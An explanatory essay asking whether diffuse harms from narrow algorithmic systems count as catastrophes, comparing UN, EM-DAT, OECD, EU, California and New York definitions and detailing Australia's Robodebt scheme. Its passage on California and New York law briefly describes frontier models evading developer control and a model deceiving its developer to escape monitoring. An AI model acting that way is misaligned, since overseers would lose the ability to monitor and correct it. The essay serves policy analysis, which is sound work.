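# Do large, diffuse harms from narrow algorithmic systems count as catastrophes?

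## What does it mean to say that narrow AI has caused no catastrophe?

A narrow AI system is software that performs one task or a few related tasks, such as recognizing faces, playing chess or ranking tax returns by how likely they are to contain errors. A general-purpose system, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, handles a wide range of tasks, including many that its developers never trained it for. Some proposals for regulating AI would ban or tightly restrict the most powerful general systems and leave narrow ones mostly alone. One reason people give or assume for this is that governments and companies have run narrow systems for decades without any of them causing a catastrophe. Whether that is true depends on what happened and on what counts as a catastrophe. Three public failures, in Australia, the Netherlands and Myanmar, are relevant to both questions.

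### Narrow systems and Aguirre's test

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues for treating narrow and general systems differently, and he explains the difference mainly in terms of predictability. A strong chess program may make moves that no human could foresee, but it will only ever play chess. GPT-4, by contrast, is a language model that OpenAI trained to produce text, and it gained abilities that its developers had neither planned nor predicted.

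Aguirre reserves the term AI for software that learns from data, which leaves out programs that follow hand-written rules. But Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) observed in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* that, on the most extreme reading, any program with an "if statement" is a narrow AI. A public agency can automate the same decision with either kind of software, so it makes sense to count both as narrow systems. However, people who vouch for narrow AI may not mean to include rule-based programs.

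Aguirre's proposal is based on three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is the ability to carry out many-step tasks or complex actions without much human oversight, as self-driving cars and financial trading bots do. Generality is breadth and the ability to learn new tasks, and GPT-4 has it. Intelligence, in his usage, means matching human experts at whatever the system does best, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins. He argues that the most acute risks arise where a system is strong in all three, and he grades systems into tiers by how many of the properties they combine. At several tiers he asks for a safety case, a documented argument that a system's risk stays below a set level.

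| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case that national authorities approve |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus features such as a permanent off-switch |
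| 4 | Any model above a cap on computing power (10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use) | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

Aguirre writes of prohibiting full artificial general intelligence, but under this scheme a system strong in all three properties can go ahead with official approval, and only exceeding the cap on computing power triggers an outright ban. Aguirre also proposes strict liability for the triple combination, so developers would pay for harm without anyone having to prove fault. Developers of systems that are weak, narrow or passive could claim a safe harbor and face ordinary fault-based liability instead. A flat prohibition on the triple combination would create a safe harbor in a broader sense, because it would not apply to systems lacking at least one of the properties.

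Aguirre does not claim that narrow systems are safe. He writes that being a tool means only that a system "isn't inherently unsafe", and he compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. He thinks systems that combine two of the properties carry higher risk and will take "major efforts to manage". He also thinks a dangerous use can matter more than the number of properties, so an expert virology system should probably be in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

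Aguirre acknowledges that existing tools have caused harm. *Engineering the future*, the chapter on tools in the web edition of *Keep The Future Human*, describes addictive feed algorithms as a harm already under way and remarks that society's failure to control them "does not bode well". It adds that AI has so far sped up the decay of the institutions through which people form a shared view of the facts, and it warns against automating judicial matters where software is likely to break legal or ethical rules. Aguirre argues that tools should be permitted because people can govern their risks as they govern those of other powerful technologies. That argument could hold even if narrow systems had already done enormous damage.

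### The argument from the record

The argument that does depend on a clean record goes like this:

1. Governments and companies have used narrow systems widely and for a long time.
2. No narrow system has caused a catastrophe.
3. If people have used a kind of technology widely and for a long time without a catastrophe, it is safe enough to leave outside a prohibition.
4. Therefore narrow systems may stay outside a prohibition.

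The second line is the no-catastrophe claim when someone offers it as evidence of safety. People usually leave the third line unstated, but without it the record is irrelevant to what the law should permit.

It is easy to show that narrow algorithmic systems are widely used. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* cites a list of about 50 applications that use machine learning to predict how individual people will behave or fare, in order to make decisions about them. The predictions cover criminal risk, insurance risk and child maltreatment, among other things. Most of these applications rely on statistical techniques that are decades old.

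A record of zero catastrophes in 50 applications is compatible with a fairly high risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each of those applications is an independent trial and that none has ended in catastrophe. If the true chance of catastrophe per application is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 50 is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 6%. Counting every deployment as a trial would give a much lower upper limit, but deployments that share a design tend to fail together, so they are hard to treat as independent. Both calculations depend on the number of catastrophes being exactly zero, so reclassifying a single case as a catastrophe would change the result.

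The full argument is hard to find in print, but its parts are common. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, came close to the second line in the 2016 paper he wrote with Spellchecker. They rate the failures of narrow AI as "moderate", on a level with cybersecurity failures, and warn that one failure of a superintelligent system could be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery. Their list of past failures is a little at odds with that rating. It includes a false warning of nuclear attack in 1983, a robot that killed a man in 2015, and the 2010 stock market "flash crash", whose losses they put at a trillion dollars (prices regained most of the loss within the hour).

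Yampolskiy still wants to keep narrow systems, but he has recently given a different reason, which is that people can test them. In a September 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, he called for permanently banning general superintelligence and getting the benefits of AI from narrow tools instead. Someone who builds software to schedule flights can list the ways it might go wrong, such as booking a departure after the date the traveler has to arrive, and check each one. Nobody can write such a list for a system that invents new physics. This argument is better than the one from narrow AI's record, but it is incomplete, because testing shows whether software does what its owner specified, and an agency can specify something harmful or unlawful.

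People who want more regulation often accept the second line too. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, published in the AI publication Transformer, argues that narrow skill in biology or hacking is enough to cause a disaster. But it describes the harms seen so far, including translators losing work and a flattering chatbot possibly contributing to several suicides, as "not yet at the kind of scale" that dominates debates about catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* likewise refers to the warning signs available "before the first catastrophe". Because both camps accept the point, neither has had much reason to examine it.

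Konstantine Arkoudas, on the other side of that debate, doubts that AI deserves special regulation. He writes in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* that errors in conventional software have done damage on a scale that "dwarfs" anything AI has caused. How much of that damage belongs to AI depends on where AI begins. Anyone who counts rule-based programs as narrow AI has to count some of it as harm from narrow AI.

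The most widely reported statement similar to this claim came in 2026 from Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford who won the 2025 Michael Faraday Prize. The Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026) lists his prize lecture for February 18, 2026. Wooldridge told The Guardian that the Hindenburg disaster of 1937, in which a German airship burned while landing in New Jersey, had destroyed worldwide interest in airships, and that "a similar moment is a real risk for AI". Landymore's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster* reports two of his examples, a deadly software update for self-driving cars and a bad AI-driven decision that brings down a major company. Both could come from narrow systems, although he was mainly worried about chatbots, which are general. Wooldridge did not say that narrow systems should go unregulated, and he was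 discussing the collapse of public confidence more than the total harm. But his warning implies that AI has not yet had a disaster of this kind.

*The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that AI's equivalent of the Hindenburg disaster happens daily. It points out that the airship crash killed 36 people, relatively few for a disaster, and mattered because it happened on film in front of reporters. The post describes AI failures as "individualized, distributed", with each one ending in a separate lawsuit or a quiet settlement. Its examples are an insurer's algorithm that denies medical claims, cars that crash under software control, and police reports that contain fabricated evidence. The post gives little documentation for these examples and doesn't try to add up the harm. It also offers no evidence for its suggestion that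 powerful institutions work to keep people from seeing the harms together. Its point about the Hindenburg still holds, because an event's visibility is different from the amount of harm it does, and a record of spectacular events measures only visibility.

The objection is that "No narrow system has caused a catastrophe" may be true only because of how people define "catastrophe", and a definition that makes it true may also make it useless as evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people. Narrow systems have probably not caused harm on that scale, but neither have asbestos and thalidomide, and nobody would infer that either was safe enough to leave alone. Under a much lower threshold, the absence of catastrophes would be evidence of safety, but it is far less obvious that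 narrow systems have caused none. The argument needs a single definition under which the second and third lines are both believable.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) criticizes a common definition of AI safety that covers only or mainly catastrophic harms from *future* systems. Someone who starts from that definition will treat the damage that software has already done as something other than an AI safety problem, however large it is.

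### Harm without an event

An AI catastrophe "might not announce itself", according to *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (The Progressive, April 2026). Diffuse harm is spread over many people, places or years, with no single event that contains it, unlike an oil spill, which has a date and a place.

Harm can build up slowly. A feed might show its users slightly angrier posts each month for ten years without showing any that a moderator would remove. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) call risks that build up through repetition and feedback "accumulative", and they coin the term "trajectory neglect" for the habit of underrating them. They give three reasons for this neglect. First, no striking moment draws attention. Second, cause is hard to assign, because a lonely person who uses a chatbot heavily may be lonely because of it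 or may have turned to it out of loneliness. Third, someone has to choose an outcome, a baseline and a period before collecting any data. The work is a position paper and does not show that chatbots do such harm. Its evidence comes from social media, including a finding that users whose expressions of moral outrage met with approval expressed more outrage later. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) summarizes a related argument by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, that debate about existential risk focuses on decisive events, such as a takeover by rogue AI, and misses accumulative ones, such as the gradual erosion of economic structures.

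Harm can also be spread across many people. A program might wrongly cut off housing support to 20,000 families in 300 towns in a single week, and each family would face eviction alone. This harm is sudden, and it is severe for each family, unlike the harm when millions of people each lose a few minutes or a few dollars.

The harm can also be to an institution. If judges come to approve whatever a scoring program recommends, defendants may no longer get a real hearing. Li and colleagues mention a mechanism of this sort, in which officials who keep relying on similar recommendations entrench one bias across many decisions.

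Definitions of catastrophe tend to miss large, diffuse harms for reasons that depend on the kind of harm. Slow harm doesn't meet any requirement that the damage come from a single incident. Scattered harm may well exceed a threshold for deaths or financial losses, but this only becomes clear if someone adds up the separate cases. Damage to a court or an agency may never show up as deaths or financial losses.

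Real cases mix the three. In the second half of the 2010s, Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaged income data to raise debts against hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as having cheated on childcare benefits, and it used a risk-scoring model to choose some of the applications that officials examined. In Myanmar, Facebook's recommender systems, which choose and order what each user sees, promoted posts that incited hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in the years around the army's 2017 campaign of killing and expulsion.

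## What do existing definitions of catastrophe and disaster count?

Relief agencies, AI regulators and researchers who study global risks each define catastrophe, disaster or serious incident for their own purposes. An event that counts under one definition may fall outside another. Most of the differences come down to six conditions:

- the severity threshold, which is the number of deaths, people affected or money lost above which an event counts;
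- the kinds of harm, which may be only deaths, injuries and damage to property, or may extend to rights and institutions;
- the single-incident condition, which requires all the harm to come from one event;
- the time span, which determines whether harm that builds up over months or years can count;
- the type of system, which matters in definitions written for AI;
- the capacity to cope, which matters if harm counts only when it overwhelms the community that suffers it.

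The single-incident condition and the time span are easy to confuse. A faulty software update that cancels 20,000 prescriptions in one night is a single incident, even if the patients fall ill over the next two years. If 20,000 pharmacists each make an unrelated mistake in the same week, the harm is quick but comes from 20,000 separate incidents.

### Disaster relief and statistics

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines a disaster as "a serious disruption of the functioning of a community or a society" that leads to human, material, economic or environmental losses. The definition, which the General Assembly adopted in 2017, has no numerical threshold and covers disruptions at any scale. Disasters arise when hazardous events combine with people's exposure, vulnerability and capacity to respond, so levees may keep a flood from becoming a disaster.

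In its notes to the definition, UNDRR includes slow disasters such as drought, desertification, sea-level rise and epidemics, and adds that the effects of frequent disasters can be cumulative or chronic. The UN's 2009 definition required losses greater than the affected society could handle with its own resources. The current definition dropped that requirement, and its notes say only that a disaster "may test or exceed" that capacity. The list of losses does not include rights or institutions, although a welfare agency or court system that stopped working properly could arguably disrupt the functioning of a society.

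People who compile statistics need a more mechanical rule. The Emergency Events Database, or EM-DAT, began in 1988 at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium, originally in collaboration with the World Health Organization. Under EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, a disaster has to meet at least one of these conditions:

- at least ten people died or went missing;
- the event affected at least 100 people, including those it injured or left homeless;
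- the authorities declared an emergency or called for international assistance.

Secondary criteria, such as being the worst disaster in a region, help with past events for which nobody has reliable figures.

The database's formal definition is stricter than these criteria. EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts* describes a disaster as an unforeseen and "often sudden" situation or event that overwhelms local capacity and makes outside help necessary. A fire that leaves 120 people homeless in a large city passes the numerical threshold of 100, but it doesn't meet this definition if the city can easily house them all. EM-DAT also covers technological disasters, but only accidents. It excludes conflict, violence and terrorism, so a massacre would not qualify however many people it killed.

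Low thresholds can still miss a lot. Radix's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* calls the thresholds of 10 deaths and 100 people affected arbitrary. It gives the example of a village of 90 people where lightning kills nine, a tenth of the population, without meeting either threshold. Radix also points out that "affected" is vague, since it is unclear whether a disaster that ruins only a cemetery affects everyone in the neighboring city or nobody. Applying the thresholds to each event separately can also exclude large, diffuse harms. If 1,000 separate landslides each killed nine people and met none of the other criteria, the database would omit all 9,000 deaths.

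These features make more sense given what the definitions are for. EM-DAT exists mainly to serve humanitarian action, and Delforge and colleagues write that its founders intended it for policymakers who prepare for disasters and manage emergencies. Someone deciding whether to send tents and doctors needs to know whether local people can cope without outside help. Knowing this is less useful for judging whether a technology has done great harm, because a rich country can absorb great harm to some of its citizens without asking for help.

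### Incidents involving AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has adapted the idea of a disaster to AI. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) proposed three levels of actual harm.

An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, to critical infrastructure, to human rights or other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. A serious AI incident involves a death or a serious form of one of these harms. An AI disaster is a serious AI incident that also disrupts the functioning of a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope".

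The only numerical threshold in any of the levels is the single death that makes an incident serious. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means, but they interpret the kinds of harm broadly. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, financial loss as harm to property, and hate speech and disinformation as breaches of fundamental rights. Damage to democratic processes can count as harm to infrastructure or to communities, depending on the country.

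The OECD definitions also allow harm to accumulate. Perset and Aranda explain that the definitions use the phrase "event, circumstance or series of events" because smaller incidents can add up to a serious one. They add that the harm can be prolonged, and that a disaster can be immediate and local or widespread and long-lasting. Every AI disaster is a serious AI incident, so a disaster can also build up from small incidents.

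Suppose a hospital's triage software wrongly sends home one patient a week for four years, and each gets somewhat sicker as a result. Each error is an AI incident, and the roughly 200 errors together could be a serious incident. They would become a disaster only if they disrupted the life of the community, for example by causing people to lose trust in the hospital and stay away.

The OECD wanted these definitions for a common reporting framework and for its AI Incidents Monitor, a public record of AI incidents and hazards. Broad definitions have few drawbacks in this setting, because the main consequence of counting an event is that someone records it.

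The EU's AI Act attaches a legal duty to a similar definition. European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, uses the term "serious incident" when an AI system malfunctions or is involved in an incident and this causes, even indirectly, at least one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
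- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough, and the Act has no higher category that corresponds to the OECD's disaster.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains how companies should apply the definition, counts an incident as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The effect can be indirect, as when a credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable and a bank then refuses them a loan. So a human decision between the software and the harm does not by itself rule out a serious incident.

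Under the draft, violations of rights, unlike deaths, count only if they significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". The Act does not contain this requirement. The European Commission justifies it by saying that regulators might otherwise receive many reports that need no action. The requirement is almost the reverse of a single-incident condition. A hiring program that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity across thousands of applications is reportable, but an isolated violation probably isn't.

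The Act's wording does not clearly cover software that does exactly what its owner wanted. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or as the documentation promises. A program that correctly carries out an unlawful policy fits neither description. However, the draft's examples of reportable violations include a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighborhoods, which somebody might have designed it to do. The OECD definition covers such software because it counts harm from the "use" of a system as well as from its malfunction.

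A separate term, "widespread infringement", comes closest to covering institutional harm. It means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests, and the European Commission gives the functioning of democratic institutions as one example. The harm must either reach people in at least two member states besides the one where it originated or where the responsible company is based, or occur at the same time in at least three. An unlawful program that hurt half a million people in one country would not qualify. A company has to report a widespread infringement under this rule only if it is also a serious incident, and then has two days to do so instead of the usual 15.

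The reporting duty applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. The Act's high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, so the duty covers many narrow systems. It does not cover all of them, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and Recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written by people.

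The Act uses another term, "systemic risk", for negative effects on public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. But the European Commission's text limits the term to risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, so a narrow system cannot pose a systemic risk under the Act, although it can cause a serious incident.

The EU's 2026 revision of the Act kept the definition of a serious incident. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrows the definition of a safety component, adds definitions for two sizes of company, and redirects some incident reports to the EU's AI Office, including those about high-risk systems built into very large online platforms. It also delays the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems embedded in products, according to *Artificial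 Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so the reporting duty will probably have little practical effect until they apply.

The threshold is low because regulators need to hear about the first death to prevent later ones. The European Commission describes the reports as an early warning system that also lets authorities order corrections and hold companies responsible.

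### Catastrophic risk in frontier AI laws

California and New York have laws that use the word "catastrophic" and attach numbers to it. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) imposes transparency duties on companies that build frontier models, the most computationally expensive general-purpose AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a company's model will materially contribute to a certain amount of harm. The harm has to pass four tests:

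1. It involves a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
2. It kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
3. It arises from "a single incident".
4. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

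These tests exclude some large harms even from frontier models. Suppose a chatbot built on a frontier model gives subtly wrong medical advice to millions of people, and 500 of them die over two years. That is ten times the threshold for deaths, but the deaths don't come from a single incident, and giving bad advice is not among the listed behaviors. The law also excludes losses in the value of equity, so falling share prices in a repeat of the 2010 flash crash would not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

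An earlier draft covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* by the policy-tracking firm MultiState, but it required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final law halves the number of victims but drops the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which might have covered a model that defrauded thousands of people separately over a year. A court could still interpret "single incident" broadly, but the drafting history would give a company a good argument against that reading.

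The law also has a lower category, the "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, as well as loss of control of a frontier model that injures even one person. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can qualify without injuring anyone if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. So California requires reports of small events, but only from frontier developers. Its whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition of catastrophic risk that also covers less powerful general-purpose models from the same companies but keeps the single-incident condition.

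New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses almost the same definition as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York State Legislature's *Section 1420*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has California's thresholds, single-incident condition and list of behaviors. The two laws differ more in the duties they impose. For instance, New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days.

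Both definitions determine which dangers a small number of companies have to assess and disclose. The California Legislature wrote that it wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies whose systems are less advanced. Precise numbers suit that purpose because a company needs to know what to look for. California's definition applies only "for purposes of this chapter", and the law doesn't imply that harm outside the definition is minor or that software outside it is safe.

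### Global catastrophes

Researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole use a much higher threshold. In the introduction to their 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković loosely define such a risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They would count an event that caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses, such as an influenza pandemic, as a global catastrophe even if some regions escaped it. They wouldn't count a major earthquake or other event that caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses.

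Bostrom and Ćirković leave the range between those points vague because they saw no need for a precise cutoff. Their definition doesn't require a single event or a short time span. Their collection has chapters on climate change and on the possibility of a lasting totalitarian government, both of which could cause damage over decades. The definition also doesn't depend on the type of technology or on a society's ability to cope.

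Their scale helps researchers decide which risks deserve attention from a field concerned with the whole world. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people belongs to a different field, which does not make it unimportant. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also sets a global threshold, roughly a tenth of the world's population, but it counts everyone affected and not only the dead.

### The definitions side by side

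| Definition | Severity threshold | Harms counted | Must be a single incident? | Time span | Type of system or cause | Capacity to cope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN: disaster | Serious disruption; no number | Human, material, economic, environmental | No | Sudden or slow | Hazardous events of many kinds | Often exceeded, but not a requirement |
| EM-DAT: disaster | 10 deaths, 100 people affected, an emergency declaration or a call for international aid | Mainly death, injury and homelessness | Criteria apply to each disaster separately | Often sudden | Natural hazards and technological accidents; no conflict | Part of the formal definition, but the numbers do not test it |
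| OECD: AI incident | Any listed harm | Health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities, environment | No | No limit | Any AI system | Irrelevant |
| OECD: serious AI incident | One death or another serious harm | Same as for an AI incident | No; small incidents can add up | Can be prolonged | Any AI system | Irrelevant |
| OECD: AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society | Same as for an AI incident | No | Immediate or long-lasting | Any AI system | "May" be tested or exceeded |
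| EU AI Act: serious incident | One death or another serious harm; large scale for rights, under the draft guidance | Health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property, environment | An incident or malfunction, but its effects can be scattered | No limit | AI that infers its outputs; the reporting duty covers high-risk systems | Irrelevant |
| California and New York: catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Death, serious injury, property | Yes | No stated limit, but one incident must cause all the harm | Frontier models that behave in one of the listed ways | Irrelevant |
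| Bostrom and Ćirković: global catastrophe | Clearly met at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion; clearly not met at 10,000 deaths or $10 billion | Serious damage to human well-being | No | No limit | Any cause | Irrelevant |

The thresholds for deaths range from a single death in the EU to 10 million on Bostrom and Ćirković's scale. The definitions also weigh money differently. Both of Bostrom and Ćirković's reference points work out at $1 million per death, while California's figures work out at about $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured. The legislature probably did not intend to set an exchange rate, but financial harm still has to be very large before it counts. An incident that took $1,000 each from a million people would not meet California's financial threshold, which is more than $1 billion.

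The definitions also differ on whether lost money is a loss of property. The OECD explicitly counts financial harm, and California includes intangible property. The EU's draft guidance refers to repair costs and requires damage of more than 5% of the purchase price, a test that is easier to apply to a damaged car than to a false debt. But it allows regulators to consider the effect on someone's livelihood, so a large financial loss might still qualify.

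All of these definitions cover damage to institutions less well than other kinds of harm. The OECD definition comes closest to counting it directly, by including harm to communities, infrastructure and democratic processes, and the EU definition counts some of it when it crosses borders. None of them specifies how badly a court or an agency has to fail for the failure to count as a disaster, so the numerical thresholds capture institutional harm only when it also causes deaths, injuries or financial losses.

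The definitions' different purposes account for many of these differences, but they don't fully explain the single-incident condition. California's earlier draft had the same general aim of making developers assess catastrophic risks, but it also covered schemes and courses of conduct. A legislature can evidently write a law about catastrophic AI risk without requiring all the harm to come from one event.

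The choice of definition also determines what would refute the no-catastrophe claim. Under the California and New York definitions, the claim would remain true even if a narrow system killed a million people, because only general-purpose models can pose a catastrophic risk. On Bostrom and Ćirković's scale, a narrow system would refute the claim only if it did harm comparable to that of a pandemic. The EU's definition of a serious incident is too broad, because it includes every fatal malfunction, and few people would call all of those catastrophes. The UN's definition of a disaster and the OECD's definition of an AI disaster are better suited to testing the claim, because they require damage to a whole community or society but do not require it to be sudden or to come from a frontier model.

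## What harm did Australia's Robodebt scheme do?

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Software compared tax records with benefit records and, when they did not match, often calculated a debt by a method that had no proper legal basis. Using this method, the government demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million.

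The most detailed account comes from a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, which the former judge Catherine Holmes led in 2022 and 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview of her report, which calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### How income averaging created debts

Australian law bases income support on what a person earns in each fortnight, so someone who earns a good wage in June and nothing in July can get support in July. Recipients declare their earnings to Centrelink, the part of government that pays benefits. Tax records are less precise. They show how much an employer paid someone and over what period, but the employer could give the period as the whole financial year even if the job lasted three months.

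The scheme worked in five steps:

1. Software compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that the recipient had declared to Centrelink.
2. If the figures differed, Centrelink wrote to the recipient and told them to go online to explain the difference.
3. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the tax office's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the employer's stated period. For a full year, that meant 26 fortnights.
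4. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid in that fortnight, the software treated the difference as an overpayment. The total became a debt, to which Centrelink could add a 10% penalty.
5. Centrelink deducted the money from current benefits or demanded repayment from people who no longer received any. It could also use private debt collectors or take a person's tax refund.

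Income averaging can produce a large debt for someone who declared everything correctly. Suppose a benefit pays A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. Then her job ends, and for the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing and receives the full A$550. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce her benefit to A$100. Averaging therefore makes it appear that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, a debt of A$5,850.

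| For each fortnight on the benefit | Using her actual income | Using her averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$450 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |
| **Debt over 13 fortnights** | **A$0** | **A$5,850** |

She owes nothing, but the calculation gives a debt of A$5,850, and the penalty would raise it to A$6,435.

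Averaging is only certain to be accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analyzed government data for the Royal Commission and found that almost no recipients who had earnings earned a completely stable amount, according to ANU Reporter. Many also received benefits for only part of the year, like the woman in the example.

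Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove they did not owe money. Previously, an official had to establish that a debt existed, if necessary by getting detailed payment records from the employer. Robodebt went back as far as five years, although the department's website had advised people to keep their payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and others were unhelpful.

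Many people never had a real chance to respond. Centrelink wrote to the addresses it had on file, which were often years out of date. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have expected averaging to decide most cases by default. The website asked people who did log on to confirm their total earnings for the period, and those who truthfully did so got no warning that the software would then average the total. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

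The Royal Commission also found that the software sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and could count the same job twice if the employer's name differed between the two sets of records. It also found that officials deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online.

Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. The New Daily (2023) reported that consumer groups argued the collectors' messages contained deliberately disproportionate threats and called for regulators to examine whether the firms had broken the law. The government canceled its contracts with outside collectors in April 2023.

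### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

Centrelink had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch only prompted a person to look into the case. Officials investigated about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the recipient, and went to the employer if that didn't settle the matter. They sometimes averaged income, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that the result was accurate.

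After the online system launched fully in September 2016, the department began sending 20,000 notifications a week. Information Age describes the aim as doing as many "compliance interventions" in a week as the department had usually done in a year. The department originally planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken about 43 years at the old pace and about 43 weeks at the new one. Not every notification led to a debt, so the number of debts grew by less than the number of notifications.

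Robodebt was fast because it removed the investigation. Officials expected most cases to run entirely online, and the predicted savings depended on this. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme.

Planners based this forecast on the mistaken assumption that hundreds of thousands of unexamined discrepancies concealed a great deal of unpaid debt. A discrepancy doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was overpaid, and officials had already examined the roughly 20,000 most promising files from each year, which probably contained most of the money. The department also had to hire many temporary staff to deal with inquiries once the online system failed. According to Eureka Street, the scheme cost the government A$565.2 million instead of saving money.

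### How many people and how much money?

Published figures for the number of people affected differ mainly because they count different groups. The clearest breakdown is in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a summary of the ruling that approved the first settlement with Robodebt's victims. The class action had about 648,000 members:

- about 381,000 had debts based wholly or partly on averaging and paid at least some of the money;
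- about 52,000 had debts of that kind but paid nothing;
- about 13,000 had paid more than they really owed;
- about 202,000 had debts that the department had worked out from payslips, bank statements or similar evidence, and were not eligible for a payment.

The usual figure of 433,000 people combines the 381,000 who paid their alleged debts with the 52,000 who did not. Other figures cover more people or measure something else.

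| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 866,857 | Possible overpayments in the original plan, before anyone had reviewed them |
| 648,000 | Members of the class action, including people without averaged debts |
| 526,000, or "more than 500,000" | People affected, on a wider definition than the court's 433,000 |
| 470,000 | Debts, not people, that the government promised to refund in May 2020 |
| 433,000 | People with averaged debts that the government had no proper legal basis to raise |
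| 381,000 | People among those 433,000 who paid or had money taken from them |
| A$1.73 billion to A$1.76 billion | The total value of the averaged debts |
| A$746 million to A$752 million | The part of that total that the government collected |

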